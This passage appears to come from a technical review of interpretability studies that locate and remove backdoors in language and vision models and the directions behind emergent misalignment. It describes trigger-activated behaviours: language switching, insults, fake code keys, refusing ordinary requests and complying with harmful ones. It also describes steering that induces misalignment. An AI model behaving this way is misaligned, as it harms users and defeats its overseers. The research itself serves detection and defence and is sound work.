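The two studies seem to disagree about whether the backdoor reuses the components that the model normally uses to process language. Lasnier and colleagues found shared heads, but classifiers trained to recognise French did not detect the trigger's signal in the middle and late layers. Both results can be true if the signal stays separate for most of the network and joins the model's usual pathway for producing French only near the output. The positions of the shared heads and the large effect of the last MLP are consistent with this explanation.

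If the signal has its own subspace in the middle layers, an investigator could delete it there without harming the model's French, but if it uses the same dimensions as ordinary French, deleting it would damage the French too.

The evidence for a separate subspace is weaker than the classifiers' failure suggests. The researchers also tried to measure the angle between the signal and the direction of natural French, but in layers 16 to 29 that direction varied too much across sentence pairs to serve as a reference. They fitted the classifiers to only 30 sentence pairs, very few for a space of 4,096 dimensions, so another classifier might have found the signal. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the trigger's direction can be separated from the direction for French. A subspace patch of the ordinary language directions in the middle layers, followed by a complement patch, would test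 this directly.

### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

*LLM Forensics* searches for individual directions in the 1B and 8B Gaperon models. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs. They then looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not in ordinary translation requests or samples of pretraining text. The comparison with translation requests rules out features that simply represent French, German or translation.

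At layer 15 of the 8B model, all three sites had features that detected the triggers almost perfectly, but only the residual stream features gave much control over the behaviour. In the best French run, zeroing a selected set of them reduced the share of triggered prompts that switched language from 82% to 3%. For German, the share fell from 92% to zero. One attention feature separated triggered prompts perfectly from the controls, but zeroing the selected attention features had no effect, and steering with them produced French in at most 1% of ordinary prompts.

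The baseline for these percentages is the model running on the SAE's reconstruction, not the original model. Some results were excluded because the model had to switch language at least half the time with the reconstruction alone. In one set of SAEs trained on text without the triggers, the reconstruction reduced the French rate to 16% and the German rate to zero before anyone removed a feature. Without the rule, the German result would have looked as if removing features had completely eliminated the switching.

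Steering was less successful than ablation. A residual-stream feature made 89% of ordinary prompts continue in French, but the features found with the German trigger produced German in at most 7% of cases in the 8B model. The researchers suggest that the model is weak in German because it saw little German text. That can't fully explain the result, because a single feature from one of the SAEs trained without the triggers produced German in 93% of cases. The trigger's own features may need other conditions that ordinary prompts don't meet.

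Features in the last layer reflected the backdoor's output. The best French feature there was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but it also fired on many others, so its precision was only 19%. Zeroing the selected features did not reduce the French rate, which rose from 71% to 77%. By that layer, the model had already converted the trigger's signal into a preference for French words.

The main figures are the best results from many combinations of settings, so they overstate what a typical SAE would achieve. The drops are also measured relative to zeroing no features. Zeroing random features of similar activity would show whether the drop depends on which features are zeroed.

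Training SAEs without the triggers is the closest this study comes to auditing a model with an unknown backdoor. These SAEs identified directions that control the output language, but revealed much less about how the trigger affects those directions. The researchers still scored features using triggered prompts, which a real auditor might not have.

### The largest weight change and the largest patch effect

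The backdoor in Lelle's classifier is in a LoRA adapter, which gives an investigator another way to choose a location. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's original weights and trains a low-rank matrix to add to each weight matrix, so the investigator can see from the adapter how much each weight matrix has changed.

Each MLP in Qwen has three weight matrices. The gate and up projections compute two sets of hidden values, which the MLP multiplies together, and the down projection writes the result to the residual stream. Backdoored adapters differed from clean ones most in the gate projection. But in patching tests on the middle-to-late layers, patching the down projection had the largest effect, reducing the backdoor's success rate from 73.3% to 3.3%, compared with 10.0% for the gate projection. Patching the value projection in the attention modules had no meaningful effect.

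This is good evidence that the MLPs matter, but weak evidence for ranking the matrices within them. The down projection comes last, so replacing its output also replaces whatever the changes to the gate and up projections contributed. Patching it would have a large effect even if its own weights had not changed. The reported rates are all multiples of 1/30. If the test used 30 prompts, the backdoor fired on three after the gate patch and one after the down patch. If it used 60, the backdoor fired on six and two.

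Weight growth also varied between models. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the largest change was in the up projection. The weight statistic that had perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters in the smaller model had an AUROC of only 0.65 here, because adapters trained from different random starting points differed more than clean and backdoored ones did. A large weight change is therefore a reason to test a component, but weak evidence that the component causes the behaviour.

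### Removing one direction from an image classifier

The cases so far locate a backdoor by position, feature or component. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) tested whether one direction is enough. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, treats each as a token, and adds another token that collects information for the final classification. The team used 33 backdoored classifiers in which the trigger originally worked at least 90% of the time. They averaged the difference between activations on the same images with and without the trigger, and used the layer where steering with that average was most effective.

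They tested the direction by steering activations and by editing the weights. Adding the direction at every token of clean images made the model classify 93.7% of them as the attacker's chosen class. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the original label in 53.8% of cases. Steering only the classification token reduced these figures to 67.6% and 21.3%.

The all-token result is weaker evidence for a single direction than it appears, because the steering vector has a separate part for every token. The weight edit tests the claim more strictly. If r is a unit vector along the backdoor direction, the edit replaces each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

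W′ = W − r rᵀW

so that no component can write along r at any token. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The edit failed on one kind of trigger in one dataset, a faint picture blended into the whole image in CIFAR100. In every other case, it reduced the success rate to below 5%.

With fixed triggers, such as a small patch in one part of the image, steering all the tokens worked from the earliest layers. Steering only the classification token had little effect at first, then its effect rose sharply over two or three layers. Which layers these were depended on the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that early layers represent the parts of a fixed trigger separately and later layers combine them. The early heads in Gaperon do something similar with the tokens of the Latin phrase.

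### A backdoor direction that overlaps with refusal

Accuracy on clean images is unlikely to reveal every side effect of an edit, and a chat model has many more behaviours that an edit could damage. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* tests the idea on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B with three backdoor behaviours: a fixed insult, a refusal of ordinary requests, and a fake secret key inserted into code. Each behaviour has two triggers. For each layer, the method estimates one backdoor direction b and a four-dimensional subspace associated with refusing harmful requests.

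Removing b alone would also remove whatever it shares with refusal. The method therefore changes the weights only along u, the part of b outside the refusal subspace. If the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace, the edit is

u = (I − RRᵀ)b

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

Since bᵀu equals ‖u‖², multiplying the second equation by bᵀ gives zero, so the edited matrix's output has no component along b. Since Rᵀu is zero, the edit doesn't change the output's refusal coordinates.

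Suppose the space has two dimensions, refusal lies along (1, 0), and b is (0.6, 0.8). Then u is (0, 0.8). If a component writes (1, 1), its product with b is 1.4, and the edit changes the output to (1, −0.75). The product with b is now zero and the refusal coordinate is still 1. Plain removal of b would give (0.16, −0.12), which loses most of the refusal coordinate. But the protected edit moves the output by 1.75 instead of 1.4, and moves it further as b approaches the refusal subspace.

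The refusal backdoor is the hardest case because its trigger makes the model refuse, so most of what distinguishes a triggered response from an ordinary one lies in the same subspace that the edit is meant to protect. Before the edit, triggered responses projected onto the refusal subspace as strongly as responses to harmful requests, although the backdoor direction separated the two groups. Ablating the whole backdoor direction could stop the unwanted refusals either by removing the backdoor or by weakening the model's general ability to refuse, and the success rate alone would not show which had happened.

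The method edits layers 12 to 34 in order, recomputes the activations after each edit, and adds a small correction where earlier edits have changed the refusal coordinates. Across the six attacks, the average success rate fell from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen. Scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1% on average. The refusal backdoor was the most persistent, and its two triggers still succeeded 11.5% and 15.5% of the time on Qwen. After the edits, the insult was no more frequent with the trigger than without it, so the trigger no longer had a measurable effect.

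A comparison on Gemma, using one of the insult backdoors, shows how much the direction overlaps with refusal:

| Part of refusal that the edit protects | Triggered prompts that still produce the insult | Change in harmful responses, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | +14.0 |
| One direction | 2.0% | +11.6 |
| Four directions, with correction | 3.0% | +5.8 |

All three edits almost eliminate the insult, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the damage to refusal. Removing the insult's direction made the model answer many more harmful requests, even though the insult has no obvious connection with refusal. Protecting a single refusal direction prevented little of this damage, so most of the overlap must have been elsewhere in the refusal subspace.

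In Qwen, harmful responses fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points across the six attacks. This average is misleading because they fell by 28.5 points on one attack and rose by an average of 1.2 points on the other five. The main experiments compare the method with other defences and with variants of itself, but not with equally large edits along random directions. The low attack success rates are strong evidence that the edit works as a defence when the trigger is known, but weaker evidence that the backdoor occupies exactly that direction in each layer.

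### Features shared by different backdoors

If one backdoor direction overlaps with refusal, different backdoors may also overlap with each other. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* tests this in Qwen3-8B. The researchers listed the ten SAE features that changed most in each of three backdoored models and kept the five that appeared in at least two of these lists. They then suppressed or amplified these five features in the same models and in four others with different backdoors.

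The results for three of the features show how uneven the sharing is. The first two columns give the percentage reduction in the backdoor's success rate when the researchers suppressed a feature. The last gives the percentage of ordinary prompts that produced the backdoor's behaviour when they amplified one:

| Backdoor | Suppressing F25828 | Suppressing F33881 | Amplifying F3459 |
|---|---|---|---|
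| Compliance with harmful requests | 89 | 98 | 58 |
| Threatening message | 97 | 8 | 1 |
| Refusal of ordinary requests | 100 | 44 | 1 |
| Dangerous advice for one country | 81 | 79 | 78 |
| Wrong sentiment label, by fine-tuning | 0 | 96 | 89 |
| Wrong sentiment label, by weight editing | 5 | 42 | 10 |

F25828 is probably not just a refusal feature. If it were, suppressing it might stop the refusal backdoor but would not also stop the one that makes the model comply with harmful requests. It may carry a signal common to several backdoors, or strong steering along it may disrupt many kinds of unusual behaviour. Steering along random features at the same strength would help to distinguish these explanations, but the main comparisons use two other directions estimated from activations.

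One of those directions came from a probe trained to separate aligned from misaligned behaviour in general. Amplifying it produced the target sentiment label on 100% of ordinary prompts in both sentiment models, but suppressing it reduced the backdoors' success by less than 4%. Sentiment classification has only two usual answers, so many disturbances could produce the one that counts as a success. The 89% for F3459 is therefore not strong evidence that it carries the sentiment backdoor.

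Transfer to the backdoor made by weight editing was weak, so the shared features may partly reflect how fine-tuning changes a model, rather than something common to all backdoors. Fine-tuning a model on the same triggered prompts with normal answers would help separate these explanations. The current results support the view that fine-tuned backdoors share some features, but not that they share a single mechanism.

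### Testing the search on a backdoor of known location

None of these studies had a known backdoor location to check its results against. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) partly solve this problem in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* by restricting where the backdoor can be. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and two Qwen2.5 models to follow instructions and to produce the sleeper model's hostile reply after a trigger tag. They froze the original weights, so the trained behaviour had to originate in the added adapters, which they placed in one layer, nine neighbouring layers or every layer.

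An ordinary LoRA adapter multiplies its input x by a matrix A and the result by a matrix B. TopKLoRA adds a selection step between them:

z = ReLU(Ax)

Δh = (α/r) B TopK(z)

Here r is the number of entries in z, which are called latents, and α sets the strength of the update. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each latent has one direction that determines when it is active and another that it adds to the output. There are 448 latents to search with an adapter in one layer of Gemma, and 11,648 with adapters in every layer.

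The search ranks the latents by how much they account for the difference between triggered and normal runs. It then tries increasingly large groups from the top of the ranking until one passes two tests on new prompts. In the necessity test, the researchers set the group's latents to zero, and the hostile reply must not appear on any prompt. In the sufficiency test, they set all the other latents to zero and compare the reply to each prompt with the intact model's reply. The share of prompts on which the hostile reply disappears must be within two standard errors of zero.

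Both tests are stricter with more prompts. If none of 1,000 prompts gets a hostile reply, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With the usual standard error for a proportion, the sufficiency test allows at most three lost replies whether there are 100 prompts (a 3% loss) or 1,000 (a 0.3% loss).

Ablating the passing groups removed the backdoor on at least 99.9% of held-out triggered prompts. When the adapters covered several layers, the model still followed instructions about as well as one that had never had the backdoor. Equivalent groups in ordinary LoRA adapters were up to ten times as large and covered at least half the adapter. Removing them was no more specific than removing a random group of the same size.

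This is consistent with the evidence for single backdoor directions, because the latents of an ordinary adapter are arbitrary coordinates. For any invertible matrix M, the product BA equals (BM⁻¹)(MA), so the same update has infinitely many sets of latents. Many latents may each contribute a little to one direction in the residual stream. The selection step in TopKLoRA removes nearly all of this freedom, which makes individual latents more meaningful but also the model easier to analyse than an ordinary one.

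Masiak and colleagues also built models in which the backdoor's location was known more precisely. During training, they let the backdoor examples update only a designated set of latents in each adapter, while the other examples updated all of them. The search then found groups of latents that lay mostly inside the designated set, far more than expected by chance. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a search can find the right place. The check is still partial, because the backdoor may use only a few of the designated latents, and the experiment does not identify them.

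### Which claims the studies support

The table separates three claims: that the anomaly can be read from a location, that the model uses that location, and that the behaviour can't arise from anywhere else. The judgements apply only to the triggers and prompts the researchers tested.

| Study | Readable | Used | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasnier and colleagues | Not tested with a classifier | Yes for early trigger positions; the shared heads have better support for German than for French | No |
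| *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* | Not with language classifiers in the middle layers | Yes, for the whole activation at the last position | For that position in the middle layers, but not for a subspace |
| *LLM Forensics* | Yes, at all three kinds of site | Yes, for selected residual-stream features | Nearly, in the best runs |
| Lelle | From the weights of the smaller model | Yes, for the MLPs in middle-to-late layers | No |
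| Karayalçin and colleagues | Yes, from average differences | Yes, for one direction | Nearly, except for one trigger in one dataset |
| *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* | Yes, along the backdoor direction | Yes, but the direction also affects refusal | Nearly for the insult and the code backdoor, less so for refusal |
| *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* | Yes, from changes in SAE features | Probably, for some fine-tuned backdoors | No |
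| Masiak and colleagues | Not tested with a classifier | Yes, for small groups of latents | Yes, within the trained adapters |

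## Worked cases: locating emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that a model learns from narrow training data. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code can't be the whole cause.

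*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, found the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

### No trigger and no obvious normal run

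Unlike a backdoored model, an emergently misaligned model has no trigger, and it may give a misaligned answer to a question once and an aligned answer the next time. How often it gives misaligned answers also depends on the questions. Nadaf reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% of the time on a set of 48.

The answers contain no fixed sentence to search for, so a second language model grades them. In Betley and colleagues' procedure, this judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is at least 50. The coherence rule excludes gibberish from the count, so an intervention that makes the model produce gibberish will also lower the measured rate of misalignment.

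The judge can also be too coarse to detect small effects. Nadaf's judge used only about ten alignment scores, so the measured misalignment rate depended heavily on how often it gave one particular score. Among his fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the same code with an educational framing did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found. He therefore used log-probability margins for small effects and judged answers for large ones. His main interventions used models trained on bad financial or sports advice, which gave misaligned answers about a quarter of the time.

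Investigators also have no clear choice of normal run. They can compare misaligned and aligned answers from the same fine-tuned model, but those answers contain different words. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning on the same prompts avoids this but, as with backdoored models, also picks up changes unrelated to the misalignment. They can also give the original model two descriptions of the speaker and keep the rest of the text fixed. The original model doesn't misbehave in either run, so this comparison can only suggest a subspace that a misaligned model might use.

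### Directions found in misaligned models

According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2025) averaged a misaligned model's activations separately over its misaligned and aligned answers, then subtracted one average from the other. Steering the original model along the resulting direction made it misaligned, and ablating the direction from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

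The transfer between models is good evidence that the direction isn't just a product of one training set. It suggests that different fine-tunes share at least one direction, but "more aligned" doesn't rule out other mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. Soligo and colleagues also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment.

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the model's middle layer. On 44 test questions, they measured which features had become more active after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with the thousand features whose activation had increased most and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

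The strongest of these, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on text by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models' activations reduced such answers. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm or satire.

The researchers used the same questions to select features and to measure their effects, so they probably overestimated those effects somewhat. Overfitting probably doesn't fully explain the effects, because the features worked in several misaligned models. When the researchers ranked features on the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top hundred.

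The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. An investigator could therefore monitor the feature for early warning of the behaviour, but a rise in its activation doesn't show that the model is already misbehaving.

The steering results are weaker evidence about location than an activation patch would be, because strong steering may reduce misalignment even if the fine-tuned model never relied on the steered feature. The results also can't show whether the middle layer matters more than other layers, because the autoencoder covers only that layer.

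### A subspace found before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for a subspace that exists before any misalignment training. For each of four areas (medicine, finance, sports and code), he built a persona subspace by contrasting the original model's activations after a "reckless" and a "cautious" description of the speaker. The average overlap between these subspaces was about half the maximum, and the six pairs ranged from 0.479 to 0.545. Topic subspaces built the same way overlapped at 0.455, so this degree of overlap is not unusual for a contrast between system prompts.

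The overlap figures come from subspaces that pool 24 layers. For the interventions, Nadaf extracted a separate subspace of up to four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. He saved these subspaces, which he collectively calls the carrier, before training any models. He then fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice while projecting the carrier out of the residual stream at those layers on every forward pass. He turned the projection off before testing.

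The table compares this experiment with two related ones. The percentages are the shares of answers that the judge counted as misaligned:

| Where and when the carrier was removed | No removal | Carrier removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From activations during fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| From activations of a finished misaligned model, while it answers | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
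| From the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.7% | 26.6% | – |

The result in the first row held up in several variations. The rate was also 0.0% for a model trained on bad sports advice, compared with 25.9% without the projection. After a second pass through the financial data, it was 0.024%, compared with 25.3%. The carrier has an average cosine of 0.565 with a direction associated with the model's usual assistant character. Nadaf therefore repeated the test after removing that overlap, and the rate was again 0.0%. He also cites Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who found that the same operation reduced misalignment in two other model sizes.

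### What removal during training can show

Nadaf concludes that the subspace is necessary and sufficient for broad misalignment. The first row of the table supports a narrower claim about necessity. Throughout training, the projection removes the carrier before later layers can use it. If misalignment never develops, the carrier was necessary for this training procedure to produce it. A model trained without the projection may still compute the behaviour partly outside the subspace.

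In the second row's test, on a finished model, the same operation removed only about a third of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). Nadaf acknowledges this difference and describes the carrier as necessary for the disposition to form but responsible for only about a third of its expression afterwards. This is reasonable evidence that the finished model uses the carrier, but not that its misalignment depends on the carrier alone.

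The remaining two thirds might be due to other routes or to a weak intervention. Later components can write to the carrier again after each of the three layers. If cautious answers normally have negative coordinates, setting the carrier's coordinates to zero may also leave the model halfway between recklessness and caution. A restoring patch would avoid the second problem by inserting the original model's coordinates on the same tokens, as Zhu and colleagues did when they studied reasoning modes.

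The training result has a more serious problem, because the projection also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the data was supposed to teach. The fine-tuned model gave bad advice in its own subject area 90.2% of the time without the projection and 0% with it. Nadaf had required this rate to stay within five percentage points of its original value. The average alignment score rose to about 93, close to the 95 that the original model scored under a small random push. We would expect these results if the fine-tuning had taught the model almost nothing.

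Nadaf points out that the two measures aren't independent, because both use the judge's alignment score. Anything that makes all answers look more aligned will reduce the narrow behaviour too. A model trained on good advice kept its behaviour completely under the projection, but this doesn't rule out such a general effect, which would leave that model's answers looking aligned. Testing whether the model can still write a reckless character on request would help show whether the projection removed a harmful disposition or the ability to represent such characters, but he did not run this test on this model.

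Testing the model with the projection still on would also show whether it learned to give reckless advice under the projection, using weights that no longer have that effect once the carrier returns. If so, the zero would reflect a mismatch between training and testing rather than a failure to learn. If the advice is harmless in both conditions, the projection probably did prevent the learning.

The random control rules out the explanation that blocking any four dimensions at these layers would have prevented misalignment. But Nadaf drew only one random subspace and used it for all three training seeds. With one draw, the p-value for the choice of subspace can't fall below 0.5. The random subspace wasn't matched for usage either, so blocking another heavily used subspace might also have stopped the model from learning.

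The results of training-time interventions also depend on the method. Drake and Eberstadt found, according to Nadaf, that steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They think the optimiser compensated for the steering. Nadaf also cites Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. In that work, penalising one of these directions during training failed because the optimiser represented the trait along other directions. So even if a direction controls a trait in a finished model, training may be able to produce that trait through other directions.

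### Inducing misalignment in the original model

To test sufficiency, Nadaf added the carrier's leading direction to the original model's activations at the same three layers. He expressed the strength of this push as a fraction of the typical activation length at each layer:

| Strength | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% | 19.8% | 45.4% |

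Across this range, at least 98% of the answers were coherent, and a random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers. At a strength of 0.50, the measured rate fell to 5.4%, but only because fewer than 5% of the answers were still coherent. Most of those coherent answers were misaligned.

This is strong evidence that the direction can induce misalignment, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning induces it in the same way. A push of 30% at three layers is large, and at that strength the steered model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one. We would need to know how far fine-tuning moves activations along this direction. If it moved them by only 5%, for example, we would learn little from the experiment about how the fine-tuned model produces its answers.

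The two halves of the claim also concern different subspaces, because the injection used one direction per layer and the removal used up to four. Apart from the outside tests of removal, all of the evidence comes from one author's experiments on one 14-billion-parameter model. Nadaf extracted the subspace from a model already trained to follow instructions, so he can't say whether pretraining or this later training created it.

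### Reading directions and writing directions

The third row of the table seems to contradict the first. For the third row, Nadaf trained adapters only on the matrices that write to the residual stream and removed the part of each update that would have made them write along the carrier. Removing it had no effect on misalignment, and the model still learned to give bad financial advice.

A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and the model's answer depends only on the second. After fine-tuning, an early layer writes (1, 0), and a later MLP, whose weights are unchanged, copies the first coordinate into the second. The final activation is (1, 1). Deleting the second coordinate from that activation stops the behaviour, but preventing the early layer from writing to the second coordinate changes nothing, because that layer writes only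 to the first. The direction written by the early layer is perpendicular to the direction that determines the answer, even though both are part of the same mechanism.

A low cosine between an adapter's output direction and a direction found in activations is therefore not evidence against either direction. An investigator also can't use the activation direction alone to choose which weights to edit.

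Updates along the carrier can produce some of the misaligned behaviour in Nadaf's model, but the behaviour can also develop without them. When he kept only the part of each update along the carrier, 11.5% of the answers were misaligned, and the model gave bad advice in its own subject area 50.7% of the time, compared with 80.1% without the filter.

Nadaf also looked for the directions that fine-tuning does write. He combined the weight changes of three misaligned models into an eight-dimensional subspace, which he calls the write core. In a new fine-tune, 17.1% of the squared size of the output-side adapter matrices lay in this subspace, compared with 0.16% expected by chance. But preventing the fine-tune from writing there reduced misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The log-probability margin fell by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for a random subspace. The constraint also made the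 model much less likely to write bad characters when prompted to.

Concentrated weight changes are therefore a poor guide to what the behaviour depends on, as they were for Lelle's backdoors. Nadaf treats the carrier and the write core as two sides of one structure, but he hasn't measured their overlap. He mentions an earlier measurement in which the carrier was nearly perpendicular to the directions through which weight changes affect behaviour, but he doesn't use it as a test because the raw data and sample size have been lost.

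### Weight edits and the returning subspace

Nadaf then tried three ways of editing weights after training. One removed a direction for the misaligned disposition from the original model, after separating it from the ability to portray bad characters. This edit reduced that ability at least as much as the disposition. Another removed the carrier's part of the weight changes in three misaligned models, which was only about 0.3% of the total change. This did not selectively reduce broad misalignment.

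In the third edit, Nadaf removed the carrier from the attention and MLP output matrices at layers 18, 24 and 30 of the original model. When he extracted the carrier again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace he had tried to clear. Adding the original direction to the activations still raised the misalignment margin at the same strength as before, 0.15.

Nadaf correctly concludes that the edit suppressed the structure without removing it, but the edit was too limited to test whether removal is possible. The residual stream at layer 18 contains the output of every earlier layer. None of those layers had been edited, so they could still write the difference between a reckless and a cautious speaker into the carrier. The later components that respond to the carrier were also unchanged, so we would expect an injection to work as before.

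Karayalçin and colleagues removed their backdoor direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and nearly all of their backdoors stopped working. A comparable edit to a misaligned language model would be a much better test. The model's answers would also need to be judged, because Nadaf measured all three edits only with log-probability margins.

Nadaf also tested whether a prompt could bring the behaviour back in the edited model, but his account is inconsistent. He reports in the main text that the margin crossed his threshold for a return, and in the appendix that it did not.

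### One direction or several

The studies found that a few directions can strongly influence emergent misalignment, but they measure rank differently. Soligo and colleagues found one direction that controls misalignment in general and others that control particular kinds. Nadaf fixed the rank at four in advance. The stable rank of his activation differences (their total squared length divided by the part along the leading direction) was between 2.01 and 2.33, so the leading direction captured 43% to 50% of the squared length.

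Wang and colleagues kept the ten features that passed their filter, so ten isn't an estimate of the behaviour's rank. The features' directions were more similar to one another than those of random features, but not identical. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors.

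The most direct test of rank comes from Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and averaged the difference between its activations and the original model's on the same prompts. They then steered the original model with this vector, or with its projection onto a subspace of rank k, which they rescaled to the full vector's length. These are the shares of 313 harmful requests that received coherent, harmful answers:

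| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.0% | 3.8% | 7.0% | 8.6% | 9.9% | 13.4% | 13.1% |

Cao and colleagues interpret the levelling off at rank 10 as evidence that the harmful direction lies in a low-dimensional subspace. But the full vector gave 23.3% and 33.6% in two tests with the same strength and layers, so the rank-15 version had only 39% to 56% of its effect. The vectors had equal lengths, so the shortfall must come from the part of the direction the projection left out.

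The sweep also doesn't show that misalignment requires ten dimensions, because each version adds a single vector at each layer, whatever the rank of the subspace used to construct it. The rank-1 result shows that the subspace's first direction is ineffective on its own. The full average difference is also one direction per layer, and it works well.

It is also uncertain how much of this effect is emergent misalignment. The benchmark measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, and Betley and colleagues found that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse such requests. Even a model that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on secure code gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the requests. Steering with the average activation difference computed from that model produced no harmful answers, so the difference did not capture whatever weakened the model's refusals.

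A single direction can induce several kinds of misalignment even if removing them requires ablating more directions. Suppose ten kinds of bad behaviour each have their own direction, with a cosine of 0.3 between every pair. Each direction could then be the sum of a shared component, with 30% of the squared length, and a separate component with the other 70%. Steering along the shared component would push the model towards all ten behaviours, but ablating it would leave most of each direction in place. The smallest subspace containing all ten directions would have ten dimensions.

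This would fit both the finding that single directions can induce misalignment and the partial effect of Nadaf's removal experiment on a finished model, but no one has tested it directly. A direct test could remove subspaces of increasing rank from a finished misaligned model and score each kind of bad behaviour separately on new questions.

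## Reading a null or partial result

A restoring patch on the sleeper model might close only 5% of the gap between an anomalous run and a normal one. The backdoor may be somewhere else, but a patch can also fail at the right site if it replaces too few dimensions or leaves a second copy of the signal in place. Patching the whole activation at the same site helps separate these explanations. If that closes the gap, the site is right and the subspace is wrong or too small. If the full patch also closes little of the gap, the investigator should suspect the site, the number of sites or the code.

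| Possible reason | Sign | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the code | A patch with a known answer gives the wrong score | Fix the code and repeat that patch in every layer and model |
| Wrong layer or position | The whole-activation patch fails here but works elsewhere | Patch whole activations over a grid of layers and positions |
| Rank too low | The whole-activation patch works but the subspace patch doesn't | Raise the rank and plot the effect on new prompts |
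| Several layers or redundant routes | Single patches do little, but joint patches do much more | Patch sites together, then repeat the search with the strongest site patched |
| Feature that is not linear | Opposite pushes along a direction have the same effect, or the effect keeps growing up to a high rank | Patch a larger subspace, then try a simple non-linear map with a random network as a control |
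| State that the model rebuilds at each token | The next few words change, and then the behaviour returns | Patch several generation steps, with control patches of equal length |

### Patches with a known answer

The architecture determines the results of some patches in advance, so an unexpected result can reveal a fault in the code. Replacing an activation with its own value must leave the output unchanged. Replacing the activations at every token position after any one layer with those from the normal run must give a restoration score of exactly 1, because the remaining layers then receive the same input as in that run. *Refit the Probe* (2026) includes a check of this kind on Mamba-130M, a non-transformer language model. Patching the last block's output at the position that produces the prediction gave a score of 1.000 in all four fine-tuned versions, which shows that the patching code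 works at that layer.

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, needed such a check. The study uses 300 questions, such as whether a patient on warfarin should take aspirin or acetaminophen for a headache. One run contains the question and the right answer, and the other contains the question and a wrong answer. Marín copied the residual stream from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the right answer's logit recovered. These are the means and standard deviations across questions:

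| Model | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | −0.01 ± 0.97 | −0.05 ± 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 ± 0.97 | 0.16 ± 0.96 |
| StableLM-2 1.6B | 1.13 ± 0.80 | 1.01 ± 0.89 |

Marín found no layer that stood out in LLaMA-2 or Mistral. In StableLM, every layer seemed to restore the right answer completely, even the earliest. Marín traced this to a fault in the code. StableLM stores its layers under a different name, so the layer numbers did not line up, and the patch inserted nearly finished activations from late in the network at every layer. Marín excluded the model and released corrected code, but has not yet rerun the experiment. An investigator who tested only StableLM might have mistaken the fault for a successful result.

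The null result in the other two models is also doubtful. Marín describes runs that differ only in their final token. In these models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the activations before the final token are identical in the two runs. Copying the final token's activation at any layer should therefore give a score of exactly 1, so a score near zero is as suspicious as StableLM's. Some example answers in the paper are whole sentences, so the runs may have differed in several tokens, which would make a low score possible. Until Marín clarifies this, the null result is weak evidence about how these models process wrong answers.

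A tokenisation fault affected another null result in the study. An early version reported that none of the effects appeared in Qwen2 1.5B and suggested that they emerge only at about 1.6 billion parameters. The current version explains that Qwen's tokeniser splits some answers into several tokens, so the code read activations at the wrong position. It also adds a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which shows the effects.

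### Averages that hide an effect

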